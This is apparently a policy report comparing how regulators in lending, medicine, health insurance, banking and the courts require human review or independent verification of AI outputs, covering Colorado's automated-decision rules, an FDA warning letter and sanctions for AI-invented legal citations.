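A court order has also kept Colorado from enforcing anything so far. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the state's 2024 law in April 2026. Fisher Phillips reports that on 27 April a federal court temporarily barred Colorado from enforcing it while the case continued. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement remained suspended. Staney wrote on 3 December that the order would last until two weeks after the judge's ruling, and that the state's rules had been adopted but were not yet final.

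### Objections to Colorado's rules

Businesses had fought the presumption throughout the drafting. In July the technology trade group CCIA (2026) objected that the statute's "more than trivial factor" test set a much lower threshold than California's, and asked for rules to tighten the test. The US Chamber of Commerce made the most detailed case in October. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) argues that the presumption treats correlation as causation.

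At that stage the draft presumed influence when the decision-maker had seen an output and the decision was consistent with it. The Chamber's objection had some merit, because agreement is poor evidence that the machine influenced anyone. In the lender's example, a checker whose errors are entirely independent of the machine's still agrees with it in 86% of cases because both are usually right. Crenshaw adds that the presumption would discourage employers from using human review at all.

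Under the adopted text, as Staney quotes it, a manager who sees the score raises the presumption. Agreement with the score is no longer required, and disagreement now counts as evidence against the presumption. This answers the complaint about correlation by widening the presumption, which is probably not what the Chamber wanted. The change is defensible because, in experiments, people who see an answer are often swayed by it, and because only the employer has records of what its manager did. A manager who really conducted an independent review should be able to produce some of those records.

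The Chamber is less persuasive when Crenshaw asks the state to exclude tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as eligibility cut-offs, on the grounds that they exercise no discretion. Michigan's faulty wage averaging was also a fixed criterion set by people. A fixed rule is easier to verify than a language model, which is a reason to expect deployers to verify it.

The statute requires a trained reviewer who has authority to override the decision, considers primary evidence, understands the output and avoids defaulting to it. Crenshaw lists only the training and authority as statutory requirements, and writes that the draft rules on requested reviews went beyond them.

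Complaints about timing are stronger. Lenders represented by AFSA (2026) warned in September that they might have two months or less between the final rules and the start date to find and train qualified reviewers, give them access to primary evidence and build systems to document their work. They ended up with about six weeks. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports similar pressure from technology and banking groups. The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, but Crenshaw points out that such a statement is not binding. A deployer in a hurry is likely to buy a form with a box marked "primary evidence considered", which would be little different from the signature that the law was meant to improve on.

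Consumer groups thought the draft too weak. The privacy organisation EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay called the proposed rules a positive step in joint comments. But EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams testified that many of the rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility for harm. A plausible example is the rule that lets an employer escape the Act by rebutting the presumption, since the employer first judges for itself whether it has done so and the candidate may never hear of it.

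Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises a comment by Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student at the University of North Texas, who asks for reasons specific enough to challenge. For example, a candidate can check a statement that the file shows four months of relevant experience against a required twelve, but has nothing to investigate if told only that the employer considered "employment information". Thornhill also wants employers to record what the human decision-maker considered at the time, because they could easily embellish an account written after a complaint.

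### How near the rules come to independent reproduction

All these rules assume that the reviewer reads the output, and most also call for some understanding of how the system produced it. The rules differ on the three stronger checks.

| Rule | Primary evidence | Independent reproduction | System validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, general oversight | Not mentioned | Not required | Developers must test |
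| AI Act, remote biometric matches | Two people must verify each match | Partial: separate checks, but both people may know the software's answer | Developers must test |
| EU data protection guidelines | Reviewer should consider all relevant data | Not required | Recommended |
| UK Articles 22A to 22D | Left to guidance | Not required | Not mentioned |
| Colorado, rebutting the presumption | Substantial information other than the output | Not required, though a manager could do it | Not among the listed evidence |
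| Colorado, review on request | Required if relevant and available | Close, if the reviewer works the case through again | No duty in the statute |

Of these rules, Colorado's review on request is the closest to independent reproduction. A reviewer who starts from the payslip, applies the lending policy and reaches a figure without AI has redone the work, though they may already know the first result. The EU's rule on biometric matches is the only one that requires more than one person, but it allows both to be influenced by the same suggested match. The AI Act's general provisions require only that the overseer be attentive and well informed, and the UK's articles require less than that unless regulators or ministers add to them.

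No rule in the table requires the deployer to hide the first answer from the reviewer. A lender could go beyond the law at little cost by giving each requested review to an employee who has seen neither the 42% nor the refusal. Colorado's definition entitles the reviewer to understand the output, so the lender would show it to the employee after they had written down their own figure.

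## What regulators require in medicine, insurance, banking and the courts

Colorado's law and the EU's AI Act cover many industries. Medicine, health insurance, banking and the courts also have their own rules on checking work, some much older than AI. These rules differ in whether they require a reviewer, verification or both.

### Medical devices before sale

Some clinical software is not regulated as a device because a doctor can review the basis for its recommendations. Software that counts as a device needs evidence of its own. For the riskiest devices, the FDA requires scientific evidence that gives reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness. For most AI devices, the developer only has to show that the product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. When a new kind of device poses only low or moderate risk, the FDA can authorise it and set conditions for later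 products of the same kind.

In 2018 the FDA accepted system validation in place of a reviewer for IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina and tells a family doctor whether to refer the patient. No specialist interprets the photographs. Abràmoff and colleagues tested the software on patients at ten primary care sites. To meet thresholds set in advance, it had to detect more than 85% of patients with the disease and clear more than 82.5% of those without it. It detected 87.2% and cleared 90.7%, judged against an independent reading centre's diagnoses from more detailed images. The FDA could accept validation instead of review because specialists can establish the correct diagnosis soon after the photograph is taken.

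When a doctor does use the output, the FDA sometimes wants evidence of how the doctor and the software perform together. Its regulation for software that helps doctors detect and diagnose suspicious lesions calls for tests of whether doctors perform better with the software, as well as tests of the software alone. A developer may have to run a study in which doctors read the same images with and without the software. Such a study can measure how many of the software's errors doctors fail to catch, which most deployers never find out.

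The evidence is often weaker than this. Wu and colleagues examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices in 2021 and found that the developers of 126 had relied only on previously collected data. Such data can show how well software reads images, but not how a busy doctor will use it.

### The drug maker whose AI agent never mentioned validation

On 2 April 2026 the FDA sent a warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a maker of homeopathic drugs in Livonia, Michigan. It was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, according to NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). During an inspection in October 2025, the company had said it used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records that would comply with FDA rules.

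The letter, FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), describes these things as missing or inadequate:

- a review of the AI-written documents to make sure they were accurate and complied with manufacturing rules
- process validation, meaning evidence that a manufacturing process reliably produces what it should, before the drugs went on sale
- tests of finished batches for harmful microbes
- tests of ingredients for identity, purity, strength and quality
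- checks on whether suppliers' own test certificates were reliable
- a review of each batch's records by the company's quality unit before release
- adequate procedures and production controls

When inspectors pointed out that the company had not performed process validation, it replied that it hadn't known the law required this because the requirement wasn't in its AI agent's output.

Only the first item on the list is about checking what the AI wrote. The FDA told the company that if it resumed production, an authorised person in its quality unit would have to review and clear any output or recommendation from an AI agent. The verification requirements come from ordinary drug-making rules, which would have applied equally if a consultant had written the documents. American drug makers therefore need both human review and verification. Nothing in the letter suggests that a company could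 test less because a person had approved the paperwork, whereas Europe's draft Annex 22 would allow this for some AI models.

A reviewer might have noticed a wrong temperature in one of the AI-written procedures, but could not have noticed that validation was missing without knowing that the law required it. Apparently nobody at the company knew. Inspectors also found insects and filth in the building, which no review of documents would have revealed. The company has stopped making drugs, but some of its products are still on sale, and the FDA asked how the company would verify that they meet their specifications.

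### Who may refuse to pay for care

Health insurance laws focus on who makes the decision. Under California Legislature's *SB-1120 Health care coverage* (2024), in force since January 2025, only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues may deny or modify a request for care on grounds of medical necessity. According to AGORA's summary, *California SB 1120* (2024), the law also prohibits AI from replacing a provider's decision-making.

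California does set some requirements for the software. According to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026), the tool must base decisions about medical necessity on the patient's own history and circumstances, be open to inspection by state agencies, and undergo periodic review of its outcomes and accuracy. But an insurer has to choose what to measure accuracy against. If it compares the tool's recommendations with the decisions of doctors who had already seen those recommendations, the tool will look more accurate than it is.

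Other states have followed with differently worded rules. Nine states had laws on AI in coverage decisions as of April 2026, according to a count by the health research group KFF cited in Digital Health Insights. Becker's *7 AI health insurance state laws passed in 2026* lists that year's additions. Nebraska and Iowa both forbid insurers to use AI as the "sole basis" for a denial on grounds of medical necessity, though Iowa allows AI to carry out the initial review, according to the National Law Review. An insurer can satisfy that wording with a nominal reviewer, just as a lender can under the GDPR's rule on "solely" automated decisions.

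Texas law is stricter. The American Medical Association quotes it as barring automated systems from making a denial "wholly or partly". Read literally, that could cover a doctor's denial that relied on a software score. Utah's law, which takes effect in January 2027, requires denials to rest on the reviewer's independent medical judgment, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws*. Oklahoma has considered a weaker version. PYMNTS's *States Expand Guardrails on AI Use in Health Insurance Decisions* describes it as requiring human review but not necessarily independent judgment.

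None of these laws appears to require insurers to have another clinician re-decide a random sample of their denials. Washington requires annual reports on AI-assisted denials, and Utah will require insurers to publish their denial rates, but neither shows how many denials were wrong. California and Texas let officials inspect the tools, so a regulator there could order such a test. State insurance laws also do not apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical bills itself, and these plans cover most Americans who have insurance through work.

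The federal rules for private Medicare plans likewise require a doctor or other health professional with relevant expertise to review a request before the plan denies care as not medically necessary. Since 2024, plans have also had to consider the patient's medical history and the treating doctor's recommendations. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the programme, told insurers in February 2024 that an algorithm may assist in a decision, but that basing the decision on a larger data set instead of the patient's own circumstances would break the rules. CMS proposed further rules on AI later that year but left them out of the version it adopted in April 2025.

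If a patient appeals a denial, Medicare requires someone who took no part in the original decision to reconsider it. A plan that still refuses must send the case to an outside reviewer. But patients appealed only about 1% of denials in the years the inspector general studied. CMS auditors also examine samples of a plan's cases, which comes closer to checking the denials that nobody appeals, but the plan itself has no duty to redo a random sample.

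Redoing 300 denials would take only about 150 hours, as in the lending example. At the 13% error rate that the inspector general's experts found for refusals to authorise care in advance, the sample would contain about 39 wrong refusals. The licensing rules alone would not reveal any of them, and the Cigna doctors who reportedly signed denials in seconds were licensed too.

### Effective challenge in banking

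Bank regulators have paid more attention to the model than to the employee who reads its output. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance that the Fed numbered SR 11-7. It told banks to have models validated by people who had not built them, did not use them and had no stake in whether they passed. It also told banks to examine what happened when staff overrode a model, which an override rate alone does not show. If the overrides consistently improved the results, the model probably needed work.

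The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other regulators, replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. It keeps the idea of "effective challenge", which is critical analysis of a model by people with relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and enough standing in the organisation to get the model changed where necessary. At the lender, an effective challenger might be an analyst from outside the team that built the credit model, who finds that it underrates self-employed applicants and can insist on a correction. The employee who approves refusals one at a time can't detect that error or insist that it be corrected.

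The guidance also recommends outcomes analysis, which compares a model's outputs with what happened. Suppose a bank's model gives each of 1,000 borrowers a 4% chance of default. If the model is right, about 40 will default. If 80 do, the difference is very unlikely to be chance, and the bank should recalibrate or replace the model. Where a model relies heavily on expert judgment, the guidance recommends evaluating that judgment the same way.

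In other ways the new guidance is less demanding. It says that the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the work rather than on how the bank organises its risk staff, whereas the 2011 guidance put more weight on separating validators from developers. It allows a bank to use a model before validation if the need is urgent, with extra controls. The regulators expect the guidance to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It sets no enforceable standards, and a bank that ignores it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, although regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

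The guidance also excludes generative AI and agentic AI (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks must work out suitable controls for these systems under their general risk management. It excludes simple arithmetic too, along with fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. If the lender in the earlier example were a large American bank, the guidance would cover a statistical credit score. It would not cover a language model that recommends refusal, and probably not a program that divides repayments by income and applies a 40% limit, although the faulty mortgage rule could be in either.

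Fixed rules are easy to test without guidance, but banks have less experience of validating language models, so leaving those out matters more. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In June The Financial Express reported that regulators were questioning banks about how they used AI but were not yet being prescriptive.

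### Britain's broader definition

The UK's equivalent is Supervisory Statement 1/23, from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 for banks allowed to use their own models to calculate how much capital they need. One of its five principles calls for independent validation that provides effective challenge.

Its definition of a model includes systems with qualitative outputs, so a language model that writes assessments can fall within it. Under the framework, banks should also consider similar controls for complex fixed rules that materially affect business decisions. A British bank would therefore find it harder to treat the lender's software as out of scope.

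The PRA applies SS1/23 to AI as a supervisory expectation, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). It discussed this with 21 firms in October 2025, and asked in its slides for the meeting whether the framework was sufficient for the risks (Bank of England, 2025). An April 2026 amendment extended the statement to the models that covered banks use to test whether they would survive a crisis (Lagan, *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*).

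The framework is hard to apply to generative AI. Bank of England (2026) summarises discussions with banks and insurers in late 2025, in which several participants said that traditional validation could not continue in its present form as such systems spread. Validators have tried to understand how a model turns inputs into outputs, but participants thought this was no longer feasible for the most complex models. Several wanted more testing and monitoring of what whole systems do. This would shift validation from explaining models towards checking their outcomes, which suits language models better.

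### Why financial regulators doubted the human in the loop

In May 2026 *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, an article in the trade publication Risk.net, reported the views of an official at the Bank of England and another at the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation among major economies. Both considered human oversight of individual outputs an inadequate way to manage generative AI. According to the article, they wanted firms to assign responsibility for the integrity of the whole process, as firms did before those processes used AI.

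Making a manager responsible for the whole process gives the duty to someone who can order verification, though it does not verify anything by itself. The lender's employee could not order verification, but the lender could.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told a European Central Bank conference that having a human in the loop for every action by an AI agent "is unlikely to be realistic", according to Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. If an agent made 10,000 payments a day, reviewing each one for a minute would occupy 21 people full-time. A one-minute review would also be too slow for fast trading.

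Neither argument shows that people should stop looking at outputs. A case study by a Bank of England advisory group, described in the Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026), includes a human in the loop alongside adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a system fail, and auditable records of decisions. A person can still usefully review large or unusual payments, provided that something else checks the ordinary ones.

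### The lawyer's duty to look up the case

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a document filed in a US federal civil case certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that its legal arguments have a proper basis. In *Park v. Kim*, a 2024 case about an invented citation, the federal appeals court in New York said that lawyers must at least read the authorities they rely on to confirm that they exist and are valid. In 2025, England's High Court similarly told lawyers who use AI for research to check the results against authoritative sources.

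These rules require the lawyer who reviews an AI-written brief to verify it too, by checking it against a source that the AI did not write. Reading the brief closely does not satisfy them, nor does asking the chatbot whether its cases are real, as the lawyer in *Mata v. Avianca* did.

Lawyers who cite non-existent cases can face heavy penalties. In November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio indefinitely suspended a Cleveland lawyer who had cited four such cases in a lawsuit against the city. According to Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026), the city's lawyers reported the problem about two weeks after she filed the brief. When she was told to produce the four cases, she sent the court 1,395 pages that did not include them, and she admitted using AI only when the judge asked her at a hearing. The federal court fined her $7,500 and found that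 she had also misrepresented seven other cases. The suspension was also for neglect of clients and other misconduct, so it does not show the usual penalty for invented citations.

Courts have to decide how far the duty extends when several lawyers are involved. In a Delaware case, a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over AI-generated authorities but penalised only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that the third received the brief at the last minute but still took responsibility for its errors. The judge held him to the duty but recognised that he had little chance to perform it. The same distinction would also help an employee who has one minute to review each loan.

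In practice, opposing lawyers do much of the checking, and judges sometimes make the lawyer at fault pay for it. A New York judge ended a case over false AI citations and ordered the lawyer who filed them to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who uncovered them, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*.

### Machine evidence without an expert

Courts have stricter rules for some AI outputs offered as evidence. An expert witness who relies on AI in a US federal court must satisfy Rule 702, under which the judge decides whether the expert's methods are reliable. The rule does not clearly apply if an ordinary witness presents the same output. Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) quotes law professor Jeffrey Bellin's view that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant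 as the perpetrator.

In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707. According to UIC Law Library's *Proposed New FRE 707*, the rule would have applied Rule 702's reliability tests to "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert, except for the output of basic scientific instruments. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reports that most commentators found "machine-generated" too broad. A few thought there was no problem to solve yet, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

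The committee redrafted the rule in May 2026 to cover artificial intelligence specifically. The party offering the output would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. In exceptional circumstances, other proof would do, such as convincing validation tests and objective studies that show a low error rate. An explanatory note lists what a judge would usually consider, including:

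- whether the training data represent the population involved in the case
- whether anyone has validated the process in sufficiently similar circumstances
- what records the system keeps, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested the system, and whether the other side has access to it

This is the most complete demand for verification in any of the four sectors. A technician who only typed in a question and printed the answer would add nothing to the case for admitting it. Under the note, a judge should usually reject output from a system that nobody can explain, but an expert can overcome this by showing how developers trained the system and that validation studies found few errors.

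The draft would also put the burden of proof on the party that wants to use the machine, whereas English courts presume that computers work correctly.

But the draft may never become law. The committee decided on 7 May 2026 not to republish it before hearing from technical experts, and its parent committee agreed in June to send it back for further study, according to Proskauer. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. In early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project, amid concerns about the burden on lawyers and disagreement over how to define AI.

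### Why the sectors differ

| Sector | Is a reviewer required? | Is verification required? | When do right answers become known? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine: AI devices | Depends on the device | Yes, before sale, though often on past data | Often within days, from specialists or better tests |
| Medicine: drug making | Yes, for AI-written documents | Yes, through batch tests and process validation | Within days or weeks, from a laboratory |
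| Health insurance | Yes, a qualified clinician for most denials | Hardly, apart from some checks on the tool | Rarely, unless the patient appeals |
| Banking | Not the main safeguard | Expected for statistical models; US guidance is not binding and omits generative AI | After months or years for accepted borrowers, never for refused ones |
| Courts: citations | Yes, the lawyer who signs | Yes, the lawyer must read the authorities | Within minutes, from a legal database |
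| Courts: AI evidence | Depends on whether an expert presents it | Yes with an expert; no settled rule without one | Sometimes never |

As the last column indicates, regulators have found it easiest to insist on verification where someone can establish the right answer quickly and at low cost, as with a legal citation or a batch of medicine. Banks must wait longer, but they can eventually tell from a borrower's repayments whether the model was right.

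Health insurance does not fit this pattern. A second doctor can read the patient's file within a day, and the inspector general's experts have shown that reviewing denials again works. The lack of a duty to recheck a sample of them therefore needs another explanation, possibly that insurers lose less from their mistakes. A bank that overestimates its borrowers loses its own money, and a lawyer who cites an invented case faces an opponent who has reason to expose it. An insurer that wrongly refuses care usually saves money, and few patients challenge the refusal, so without a legal duty it has little reason to look for such errors.

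Lawmakers may also have been responding to the complaint that machines were refusing care. That complaint accounted for much of the public anger behind the insurance laws, and a rule that only doctors may deny care addresses it directly. A requirement to redo a sample of decisions would instead address wrong refusals, whether software or a doctor made them.
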